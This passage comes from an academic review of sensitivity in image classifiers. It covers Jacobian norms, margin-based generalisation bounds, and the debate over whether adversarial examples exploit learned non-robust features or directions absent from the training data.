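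The softmax alone could explain the result for the Jacobian norm, because a trained network is confident at its training images. But the switches occur before the softmax, so the agreement between the two measures means that the layers themselves must also behave differently near the data. A map of a plane through three training digits, made for a different network, suggested the same. Before training, the places where neurons in the last hidden layer switched had no visible relation to the digits, but after training they were sparse near the digits.

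The curves are averages over the 128 runs, so they can hide peaks in sensitivity along individual paths. A random ellipse consists of the points $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussian random vectors. Every point on it has the same distribution, so the average has to be flat even if each network has sharp ridges. On the other two kinds of ellipse, averaging blurs peaks that occur at different places in different runs. The curves therefore can't show whether sensitivity was highest exactly where the label changed.

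The rise in sensitivity between digits of different classes could be due to unfamiliar images or to nearby decision boundaries. Novak and colleagues point out that blends of different digits are further from the data manifold than blends of the same digit. But a loop through three classes also has to cross at least three decision boundaries, whereas a loop within one class need not cross any. Comparing the ellipses therefore does not separate the two explanations.

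The rise in FTLE along an adversarial path is ambiguous in the same way, because the path moves away from a training image and towards a boundary at the same time. But Storm and colleagues found that the FTLE falls again beyond the boundary, which favours the boundary as the explanation. If unfamiliarity alone caused the high FTLE, there would be no obvious reason for it to fall, since the perturbed 9 keeps moving away from where it started and does not come to look like a real 4. Saturation of the network's tanh neurons may also have contributed to the fall.

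### Sensitivity and the accuracy gap

A network can learn its training set perfectly and still do badly on new images. Novak and colleagues examined whether the Jacobian norm is related to this gap between training and test accuracy. They averaged the norm over the test images, which requires no labels.

The researchers also trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in one respect. In the most extreme comparison, one network had the true labels and the other had random ones. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but random labels contain nothing that helps with new images, so the network trained on them had to generalise far worse. It was also more sensitive, which is plausible because random labels often differ even between very similar images, and the network then has to change its answer over a short distance. Smaller generalisation gaps also went with lower Jacobian norms when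 the researchers added shifted and flipped copies of the training images, replaced a saturating activation function with ReLU, or trained on small batches instead of the whole training set. The number of switches was also lower when the gap was smaller, except in the comparison of batch sizes.

The largest experiment used 335,671 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 2 to 65 layers, widths from 1 to 65,536 neurons, five activation functions and five optimisation methods. Among networks that had learned all or nearly all of their training set, those with higher Jacobian norms had larger generalisation gaps. The relationship also held on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small clothing pictures). The number of switches did not predict the gap here, because it depends heavily on how many neurons a network has.

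The Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. An approximation that Novak and colleagues derive for single images suggests why. Suppose that the gradients of all logits have about the same length everywhere, and let $M$ be the average of its square. The gradient of the true class's probability $p_y$ then has a length of

$$\|\nabla p_y\| \approx c\,\sqrt{M}\;p_y(1-p_y)$$

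with $c$ between 1.05 and 1.41 for ten classes. The approximation matched measurements at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images well. Much of the variation between images in that network therefore seems to come from its confidence. This is the softmax effect from the Gaussian examples, and it doesn't require a ridge at the logits.

The formula also implies that low sensitivity cannot identify correct answers. The factor $p_y(1-p_y)$ is about 0.001 whether the network gives the true class a probability of 0.999 or 0.001. Novak and colleagues found misclassified test images at which the Jacobian norm was orders of magnitude smaller than at correctly classified ones. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, so high sensitivity is stronger evidence of an error than low sensitivity is of a correct answer.

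Sensitivity can differ between training and test images. Sokolić and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 5 layers on 5,000 MNIST digits, normalising the weights, and recorded the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on the training set and on the test set. As they added layers, this maximum fell on the training images but rose on the test images, while test accuracy improved. These Jacobians include the softmax, and the deeper networks assigned nearly all the probability to one class for every training digit, which would lower the training values. The maximum on the test set may come from a single ambiguous digit, so the result doesn't show that typical test images became more sensitive. It does show that the maximum on training images can be a misleading guide to the maximum on new ones.

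These results are correlational, and a network's architecture could affect both its sensitivity and its test error. Training with a penalty on the Jacobian provides better evidence of a causal link. Sokolić and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with either this penalty, applied at the training images, or weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. With 1,000 training images, test accuracy was 96.03% with the Jacobian penalty and 94.00% with weight decay. With 50,000, it was 99.35% and 99.10%.

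### From a margin to a bound on test error

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, give a theory connecting a model's local behaviour at training points with its error on fresh draws. They divide the space of all labelled examples into $K$ cells without using the training set. A learning method is $(K, \epsilon)$-robust if the trained model's loss at any example differs by at most $\epsilon$ from its loss at any training example in the same cell. The condition does not restrict the loss in cells that contain no training example.

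The bound follows in two steps. Within an occupied cell, replacing the training examples by fresh ones changes the average loss by at most $\epsilon$. The share of the $n$ training examples that fall into each cell also differs somewhat from the cell's true probability, but a standard inequality limits the sum of these differences. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$

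$$|\text{expected loss} - \text{training loss}| \le \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

A classifier with a margin fits this scheme well. Suppose every training image is at least $\gamma$ from the decision boundary, no two points in a cell are more than $\gamma$ apart, and all examples in a cell have the same true label. Then the classifier gives every point in an occupied cell the label it gives the training image there. The loss is therefore constant in each occupied cell, so $\epsilon = 0$, and we only need to find the margin and count the cells.

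Sokolić and colleagues obtain the margin from the Jacobian, using the guarantee from the background section that an image with logit margin $m$ keeps its label within a radius of $m/(\sqrt{2}\,S)$. Here $S$ is an upper limit on the spectral norm at the logits within that radius. (The radius printed in their theorem is twice as large, which fails for two logits that change at equal rates in opposite directions, but this doesn't affect how the bound scales.) They also replace $S$ with simpler limits, such as the product of the spectral norms of all weight matrices, which are valid but usually far too large.

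In practice, Sokolić and colleagues approximate $S$ by measuring the Jacobian at the training images, but this approximation is unreliable when sensitivity rises along an adversarial path. In the earlier example with a logit margin of 3 and a slope that climbs from 1 to 3, dividing the margin by the slope at the image gives 3 units, twice the true distance of 1.5. Dividing by 3, the steepest slope on the path, gives 1 unit, which is a valid lower bound if the slope is no steeper anywhere nearby.

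### How many cells there are

The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Cells of side 0.1 divide a line of length one into 10 pieces, a unit square into 100 and a $k$-dimensional unit cube into $10^k$. With ten classes, $K$ is $10^{k+1}$. The following values omit the small term containing $\delta$.

| Dimension $k$ | Cells $K$ | Bound on the gap with 60,000 images | Images needed for a bound of 0.1 |
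|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 139,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.48 | 1.4 million |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1.5 | 14 million |
| 10 | 100 billion | 1,520 | 14 trillion |

With as many training images as MNIST has, the bound already exceeds 1 in four dimensions, which makes it useless because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. The required margin also grows with the dimension, because the diagonal of a cell is $0.1\sqrt{k}$. Handwritten digits surely vary in more than four ways, yet networks trained on them have gaps between training and test error of at most a few percentage points. The bound explains why low sensitivity should help, but it is far too loose to predict the actual error.

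Xu and Mannor acknowledged that their bound's dependence on the number of cells is a disadvantage. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) replaces their bound with one that depends only on the training samples, and reports an exponential improvement on common datasets. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that this improves the term for sampling uncertainty but leaves the role of $\epsilon$ unchanged. It also notes that a model can generalise well even if the method that produced it is not robust. Xu and Mannor had shown that a weaker kind of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation, but robustness defined with fixed cells is only sufficient.

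Counting cells also shows why fresh draws and perturbed copies need separate treatment. With ten dimensions, each class has ten billion cells, so 60,000 images can occupy only a tiny fraction of them. This can be harmless for fresh draws if the empty cells have a low total probability, but an attacker can move an image into one. The margin guarantees the label of a perturbed copy within $\gamma$ of its training image, but an adversarial path from that image must travel at least $\gamma$ to reach the decision boundary. The bound gives no information about sensitivity or labels beyond that distance.

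The theorem assumes that new examples have the same distribution as the training examples, so it does not cover images from a different source, even if nobody has tampered with them. Sokolić and colleagues trained a network to recognise 81 hand gestures in depth images of six people. With 50,000 training images and the Jacobian penalty, it correctly classified 97.54% of new images of these people, but only 46.78% of images of four other people. The second figure was slightly lower with weight decay, at 45.12%. A new person's hand may differ from the training hands by much more than any margin around the training images.

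### Finding the boundary to predict test error

If a large margin helps a classifier generalise, networks whose training images are farther from the decision boundary should do better on test images. In *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2024) found that this pattern usually fails when distance is measured to the nearest boundary in any direction, but holds much better when the directions are restricted.

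Mouton and colleagues used a public collection of 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. The networks fall into eight groups. Those within a group were trained on the same images with different settings, and all the networks fit their training data almost perfectly. For each network, they took up to 5,000 correctly classified training images and averaged their distances to the decision boundary. They then checked whether networks with larger averages had higher test accuracy.

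Their restriction comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images vary most. They kept only the first 3 to 8 of these directions, depending on the dataset, out of thousands. If the rows of $P$ are the chosen directions, the first-order distance from an image of class $a$ to the boundary with class $b$ becomes

$$d \approx \frac{z_a - z_b}{\|P\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_b)\|_2}$$

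The formula is the usual estimate of the distance, except that the projection $P$ removes any slope in the other directions. Because the slope changes as the image moves, Mouton and colleagues apply the formula repeatedly, as in the DeepFool attack. At each step, they compute the distance to every other class and move the image a quarter of the way towards the closest boundary. They keep every pixel within the range that occurs in the dataset. The search usually ends after 2 to 10 steps.

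Restricting perturbations to the chosen directions can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose networks A and B both have a logit margin of 3 at some image. A's margin has a slope of 0.5 within the chosen directions and 3 at right angles to them, while B's slopes are 1 and 2. Without the restriction, the decision boundary is about 0.99 units away for A and 1.34 for B, so B looks safer. Within the chosen directions, the distances are 6 and 3, so A looks safer. If new images differ from the training images mainly in these directions, the second ranking is the relevant one for test error.

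Mouton and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows five of the eight groups.

| Training images | Restricted input margin | Ordinary input margin | Margin at first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
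| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Average of all eight groups | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

An average of 0.66 means the restricted margin puts about 83% of pairs of networks in the right order, compared with 62% for the ordinary margin and 50% for guessing. The competition used a stricter score, based on how much information a measure gives about the accuracy gap when the network's settings are already known. On the four groups reserved for testing, the restricted margin scored 27.3 and the winning entry scored 22.9.

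The ordinary margins in the table are one-step estimates. Mouton and colleagues also used iteration to locate the unrestricted boundary more precisely, but the resulting margins predicted test accuracy even less well. The choice of directions therefore seems to matter, rather than the precision of the estimate. They confirmed this by searching for the boundary within blocks of ten successive principal components. The correlation between margin and test accuracy fell gradually as they moved to components with less variation, and eventually became negative. They suggest that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction that is irrelevant to new images from the same source.

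The restricted margin is less reliable for comparing networks of different depths. On CIFAR-10, networks with two convolutional layers showed a different relationship between margin and accuracy from those with six. The measure could also fail on a dataset constructed so that the direction of greatest variation does not help tell the classes apart, though Mouton and colleagues found no sign of this in natural images.

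Ordinary attacks, including the one that took the 9 to the 4, have no such restriction. The length of an adversarial path and the sensitivity along it are relevant to perturbed copies, but these results suggest they may have little relation to the error on newly drawn inputs.

### What a measurement at one point leaves out

Researchers continue to propose measures that need only the image itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, use the matrix

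$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k\,(\nabla \log p_k)(\nabla \log p_k)^\top$$

where the gradients are with respect to the input. For a small change $\delta$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new class probabilities are from the old ones, is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. The largest eigenvalue of $F$, written $\|F\|$, thus describes the response to the worst small change of a given length. For two classes, it equals the $p(1-p)\|\nabla L\|^2$ that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used in the Gaussian case. In general,

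$$\|F\| \le 2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\|J\|_2^2$$

with $J$ the Jacobian at the logits. (The theorem in the paper omits the factor 2, but two classes that tie at 0.5 show that it is necessary.) The measure is therefore small wherever the network is confident, unless the logits are very steep.

Zhang and colleagues compared local sensitivity with attack success rates, not test error, so their evidence concerns perturbed copies of images. They tested four networks on CIFAR-10 with 20-step versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation.

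| Network | Mean of $\|F\|$ | Mean of $1/\|F\|$ | Carlini–Wagner success (%) | PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55 | 94.81 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29 | 55.95 |

They report a strong correlation with vulnerability, but four networks are hardly enough to establish one. VGG16 is the most robust in every column, but the order of the others depends on the attack and on how one averages $\|F\|$. The transformer ViT-B-16 is more robust than ResNet18 by the mean of $\|F\|$ but less robust by the mean of $1/\|F\|$, which agrees with both attacks. A few extremely confident predictions can dominate the mean of $1/\|F\|$, which probably explains its very large value for VGG16. In a separate test, adversarial training lowered ResNet18's mean $\|F\|$ by 66%, from 2.38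 to 0.82, and the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell by a similar proportion.

Zhang and colleagues interpret a low $\|F\|$ at a confident prediction as a sign of a stable region. But high confidence can offset a steep slope, so $\|F\|$ at the image alone can't distinguish a steep classifier from a shallow one. In the background section's example, a two-class classifier whose logit has a constant slope of 2 has an $\|F\|$ of 0.18 at an image 1.5 units from the decision boundary. A classifier with a slope of 10 has the same $\|F\|$ at an image only 0.63 units from its boundary, because its probability there is much closer to 1.

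Following a path to the boundary distinguishes the two classifiers both by the distance and by the peak value of $\|F\|$, which is 1 in the first classifier and 25 in the second. However, this method requires choosing an attack, and the result depends on the path the attack takes. A measure at a single point avoids that choice, and computing it for both classifiers at several points along the same path would combine the two approaches.

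## Whether the attack follows learned features or directions absent from the data

Researchers have proposed different explanations for the directions that gradient-based attacks take. One is that the training images do not vary in these directions, so nothing in training pushed the network to ignore them, and the attack exploits sensitivity left over from before training. Another is that the network has learned patterns that are too faint for people to notice but help it predict the class accurately, and the attack alters these patterns.

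### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, derive the off-data explanation from the way gradient descent works. A neuron in the first layer receives the signal $w \cdot x$, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is

$$\nabla_w \ell = c\,x$$

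where the number $c$ measures how strongly the loss reacts to the neuron's signal. Each training step therefore changes $w$ by a combination of training inputs. If these inputs all lie in a subspace $P$, the component of $w$ at right angles to $P$ never changes and keeps its random initial value. This part of the argument does not depend on the later layers, so it also applies to deep, fully connected networks.

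In the simplest case, the classifier is linear and every training input lies on the first axis of the plane. Suppose the weights after training are $(1, 3)$. Training may have changed the 1, but it cannot have changed the 3, because the second coordinate was always zero. The input $(2, 0)$ has a logit of 2. Along the axis that contains the data, the decision boundary is 2 units away, at the origin. Along the gradient, it is only

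$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.63$$

units away, at $(1.8, -0.6)$. Of the drop of 2 in the logit, 1.8 comes from the movement in the off-data direction.

Testing the classifier on more data from the same source would not reveal this weakness, because the weight of 3 has no effect on inputs on the first axis. A classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ would have the same accuracy. The full Jacobian at a training point reveals the weakness, since its norm is $\sqrt{10}$ while the slope along the data is 1. Local measurements at training points can therefore provide information about unfamiliar inputs that accuracy on the data does not, provided that they cover all input directions.

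Melamed and colleagues extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons, training only the first-layer weights. The inputs have $d$ dimensions, and the data do not vary in $\ell$ of them. If $k$ neurons are active at an input in $P$, the off-data part of the logit's gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With 784 pixels, data confined to 32 dimensions and half the neurons active, this is about 0.49. By the first-order estimate, an input with a logit of 3 is at most about 6 units from the boundary. An input with entries of typical size 1 is 28 units long, so a perturbation of 6 units is relatively small.

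A large gradient at one point does not prove that a small perturbation changes the label, because the slope may flatten out. Melamed and colleagues therefore also construct a perturbation that changes the label. They add up the off-data weight components of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each neuron responds mainly to its own term in this sum. Moving along the sum raises the signals that lower the logit and does not raise the others. The same direction works for every positively classified input in $P$, and the opposite direction works for every negatively classified one.

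This proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most three hidden neurons for 784 pixels. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their method, and their experiments suggest that the effect is more general. They reduced MNIST to its 32 main directions of variation, trained three-layer networks on it and attacked 200 images with projected gradient descent. Starting with smaller first-layer weights increased the distance to the boundary for off-data and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

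Penalising large weights has a similar effect. With step size $\eta$ and penalty $\lambda$, each training step multiplies the off-data components by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, they shrink to under 1% of their initial size after 50,000 steps. In the linear example, the off-data component would shrink from 3 to 0.02, and the nearest boundary point would be almost exactly 2 units away.

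Real images do not fit the assumption exactly. According to Melamed and colleagues, 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, which leaves some variation in many of the others. The argument is exact only for directions in which the training images do not vary at all, such as pixels at the edge that are black in every training image (if black is stored as zero). If the images vary even slightly in some direction, gradient descent can change the weights in that direction, and the network can learn from the variation.

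### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that helps classify ordinary images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can remove this positive correlation by slightly changing each input. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

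Their main experiment starts with a normally trained network and the CIFAR-10 training images:

1. Choose a target class for each image, such as "cat" for an image of a dog.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class, so that an image that still looks like a dog counts as a cat.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

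In one version, they chose the targets at random. In another, the target depended only on the original class, so all dogs might be given the target "cat". They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
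| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed targets provide the stronger evidence. If the new network learned only from what people can see, it would learn to call dogs cats and would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. Instead, it reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in unperturbed images of cats.

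Purely off-data perturbations could not have this effect. In the linear example, continuing the attack past the boundary turns $(2, 0)$ into $(1.7, -0.9)$, which is then labeled negative, and $(-2, 0)$ into $(-1.7, 0.9)$, which is labeled positive. A new classifier can separate these two points by the second coordinate, but that coordinate is zero for all ordinary inputs, so it cannot help classify them. If the classifier uses the first coordinate instead, it will get every ordinary input wrong.

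Attacks also transfer between networks, so an image perturbed to fool one network often fools another. Learned features explain this easily, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns. Perturbations that exploit only a network's initial weights should rarely transfer, because those weights are independent of another network's. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that were more accurate on ordinary images were also more susceptible to attacks transferred from the original network, as one would expect if both results depend on shared features.

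### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. With random targets, a visible feature starts out unrelated to the new labels, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh tested this by training a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features can account for a substantial part of the random-target result. With fixed targets, the more important version of the experiment, accuracy was 6.81%, below chance. Goh found no sign of leakage there, though a linear test could miss more complicated robust features.

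Another objection is that the perturbations may be unnecessary. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In a variant of the experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a network trained on those pictures recognised 91.04% of real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels transfer what the first network has learned to the second, a process known as distillation.

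Ilyas and his co-authors replied to this and other comments in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They agree that the new network learns the old network's features, but argue that this supports their view. If the first network labels green images as frogs, a new network trained on its mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which helps on real photographs. Distilling a feature that was useless on ordinary images would not help. This reply is reasonable, but Wallace's result still means that good test accuracy alone does not show how much of the information came from the perturbations.

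Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the outcome depends on the attack. He trained eleven networks of the same design and attacked one of them. Each step of the attack lowered that network's loss for the target class and the other ten networks' average loss for the true class. The resulting images fooled the attacked network but not the other ten. He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, using the next class in the list as the target.

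| Attack | Success on a new network (%) | Accuracy after training on the relabelled images (%) | Agreement with the shifted labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ordinary | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| L∞, Nakkiran's | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| L2, ordinary | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

All four attacks fooled the original network more than 98% of the time. The last column shows how often the new network gave ordinary test images the label one place further down the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content. It usually did so after Nakkiran's attack, so his perturbations evidently contained almost nothing that helps to classify ordinary images.

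The result also weakens the distillation objection. As in Wallace's experiment, the original network assigned the labels to Nakkiran's images, but a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify correctly. Engstrom and colleagues make this point in their reply and accept that some adversarial examples are bugs of a particular network. They claim only that fixing these bugs would not be enough, because ordinary attacks can still exploit useful features.

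Nakkiran pictures the loss gradient as the sum of a feature component on the data manifold and a random component off it. An ordinary attack follows both, while his is meant to follow only the random component. This picture would reconcile the two explanations, but he selected perturbations by whether they fooled other networks and did not measure how far his images were from the manifold.

He also gives an example that fits neither explanation. The task is to tell nearly white images from nearly black ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels changed its answer on almost all test images when each pixel shifted by at most 0.01. The network was still robust after one epoch. Fitting the wrong labels forced its output to change steeply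 between neighbouring images, although the data contained no fragile feature and varied in every pixel.

### Useful features in low-variance directions

A perturbation can follow a learned feature while being almost entirely in an off-data direction, if that term includes directions with very little variation. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The log-odds of the best classifier are

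$$L(x) = 2\,x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$$

Dividing by the variance gives more weight to directions in which the data vary less. Suppose two classes have centres $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$, with standard deviations of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. A classifier can reach 84% accuracy using either coordinate alone and 92% using both. The log-odds are $2x_1 + 20x_2$, so the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the second coordinate, which has 1% of the first coordinate's variance.

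An attack on the input $(1, 0.1)$ reaches the decision boundary after moving about 0.2 units, at about $(0.98, -0.10)$. It barely changes the first coordinate but moves the second to a value typical of the other class. A method that keeps only the main direction of variation would discard this movement as absent from the data, even though it changes a useful feature.

The example may also help explain why Mouton and colleagues found lower test accuracy when the boundary was farther away in low-variance directions. A classifier that ignores the second coordinate never changes its answer when only that coordinate changes, but its accuracy is 84% instead of 92%.

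The sizes of the data and off-data parts of a perturbation are therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations. In both invented examples, at least 90% of the drop in the logit comes from the second coordinate. The examples differ in whether that coordinate carries information about the class in ordinary data, which the relabelling experiment can test.

### Directions to which networks are insensitive

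In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) adapted DeepFool to search for a network's nearest decision boundary within a chosen set of directions. They found that the boundary was usually far away in directions where the data offered no useful signal. If networks kept their initial sensitivity in those directions, the boundary should have been close in all of them.

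In their first test, they generated points in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. For a network with ten hidden layers, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction, 12.4 when the search could use all 99 others, and 102 in three random directions at right angles to the separating one. The noise varied from point to point, so the network could learn during training to ignore it. Melamed and colleagues' off-data argument concerns directions with no variation, so these results do not contradict it.

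Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided image perturbations into frequency bands, from coarse patterns to fine ones. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins for coarse patterns and large ones for fine patterns. To check whether this was due to the architecture, they swapped the coarse and fine components in all training images and trained new networks. The order of the margins largely reversed, so it must depend on the data.

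One of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the off-data argument. They removed the finer half of the frequencies, horizontally and vertically, from all CIFAR-10 training images and trained a convolutional network on the result. The network's decision boundary was very far from the images along the removed frequencies, even though the images had no variation there and leftover sensitivity might have brought the boundary close. An existing CIFAR-10 network also lost its sensitivity to fine patterns after a few more epochs of training on the filtered images.

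One possible reason is that Melamed and colleagues prove their results for fully connected networks, whereas a convolutional filter sees only small patches. Patches of a smooth image can still vary slightly in every direction the filter responds to, so training can change all of the filter's weights. Another possible reason is that training such networks commonly includes a penalty on large weights, which would remove leftover components of the initial weights. Even if some initial sensitivity remains, the weights in other directions may have grown so much that it no longer matters.

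Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also show that the features a network uses can change abruptly with the data. In a problem where either of two directions could separate the classes, one of them linearly, networks made almost no use of the linear direction when the gap between the classes along it was below 0.2. They used a complicated alternating pattern in the other direction. When the gap was above 0.5, they used the linear direction. All these networks classified the test data perfectly, but attacks on them would follow different directions.

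### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Separating adversarial examples on the data manifold from those off it requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore generated a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter, so all the images it can produce form a known manifold. They also used images of handwritten characters and clothing, whose manifolds they approximated.

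Stutz and colleagues attacked networks with projected gradient descent and found the closest point on the manifold to each adversarial letter. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. They take this to mean that ordinary adversarial examples are off the manifold. But the angle alone is weak evidence about why the attack works. The letters have only six continuous parameters, and in 784 dimensions even a random perturbation would typically have more than 99% of its length at right angles to six given directions. The result is also compatible with the attack following useful features that change the pixels only slightly.

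To find adversarial examples on the manifold, they changed the parameters of the generating program instead of the pixels, searching for a shifted or rotated letter that the network misclassifies. For the other datasets, they used a generative network in place of the program. An on-manifold example counts only if its true class has not changed, since otherwise the prediction should change too. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they often looked like meaningful edits, such as an 8 without its tail.

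Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, while robustness to ordinary attacks is largely independent of the amount of training data. On a dataset of faces, the average size of the perturbation needed led to the same conclusion. This second measure is useful because the ordinary attacks, which could change every pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, might have been too strong for their success rate to show any improvement.

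If the path from the 9 to the 4 also leaves the manifold almost at right angles, as seems likely for an unrestricted attack, the network's 98.88% test accuracy provides little information about that path. It would be more informative about a path on which the 9 gradually turns into a differently written 9 that the network classifies as a 4.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still treat the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which appear to be blind spots of one set of weights. The paper criticizes the feature theory for leaving out such bugs, although Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged in 2019 that bugs exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition,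 in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

*ARMOR* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in aerial images, applies the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold attacks to physical attacks. It likens patches placed on an object to on-manifold attacks, because the patches alter relevant parts of the image, and argues that adversarial training on pixels mainly protects against off-manifold attacks. Learning an approximate manifold takes around 10,000 images, which the paper mentions as a practical obstacle.

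### What the explanations imply for sensitivity along a path

The simplest form of the off-data explanation implies that sensitivity is already high at the clean input. In the linear example, the logit's sensitivity is $\sqrt{10}$ there and stays the same up to and past the boundary. But in the digit network of Storm and colleagues, the FTLE was low at the clean 9, so the network cannot have been very sensitive there in any direction, including the off-data ones.

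Leftover weights could still have determined the path. In a deep network, the Jacobian at the last hidden layer is a product

$$J_L(x) = R(x)\,W^{(1)}$$

where $W^{(1)}$ contains the first-layer weights and $R(x)$ everything after them. The off-data part of $W^{(1)}$ is the same everywhere, but $R(x)$ changes along the path. When the later layers become more sensitive near the boundary, they can also amplify signals that come in through the leftover weights. Training would then have created the ridge, even if the attack reached it in a direction that training never used.

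The later layers receive no information about which input directions produced a signal. The digit network has 20 neurons in its first layer, so it reduces each image to 20 numbers. If there are at least 20 off-data directions and the first-layer weights along them have rank 20, then some off-data perturbation gives a 9 exactly the same 20 numbers as a particular real 4. The rest of the computation is then identical for both images, so they have the same FTLE. The perturbation might be too large for an attack to use, but it shows that sensitivity can be low at the end of a path even if the image contains no feature of a real 4.

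If the attack follows learned features, sensitivity could plausibly also rise and then fall. The perturbation weakens the faint patterns of a 9 and strengthens those of a 4 until the hidden layers respond as they do to a real 4. However, sensitivity does not have to change in this way when an attack follows features. In the Gaussian example, the attack follows a useful feature, but the logit is equally sensitive everywhere.

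An FTLE profile therefore cannot show which explanation applies to a given path, but two further tests could help. The first applies the same perturbation to networks with different initial weights, where it should usually fail if it exploits only leftover weights. The second repeats the relabelling experiment with the final images of many adversarial paths. If a network trained on 9s perturbed into 4s, and on similar examples for the other digits, then recognised ordinary digits, the paths would have followed features of the data. The measured sensitivity would then be to patterns that also occur in new samples, even though the perturbed images do not.

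## The decision boundary around a single test image

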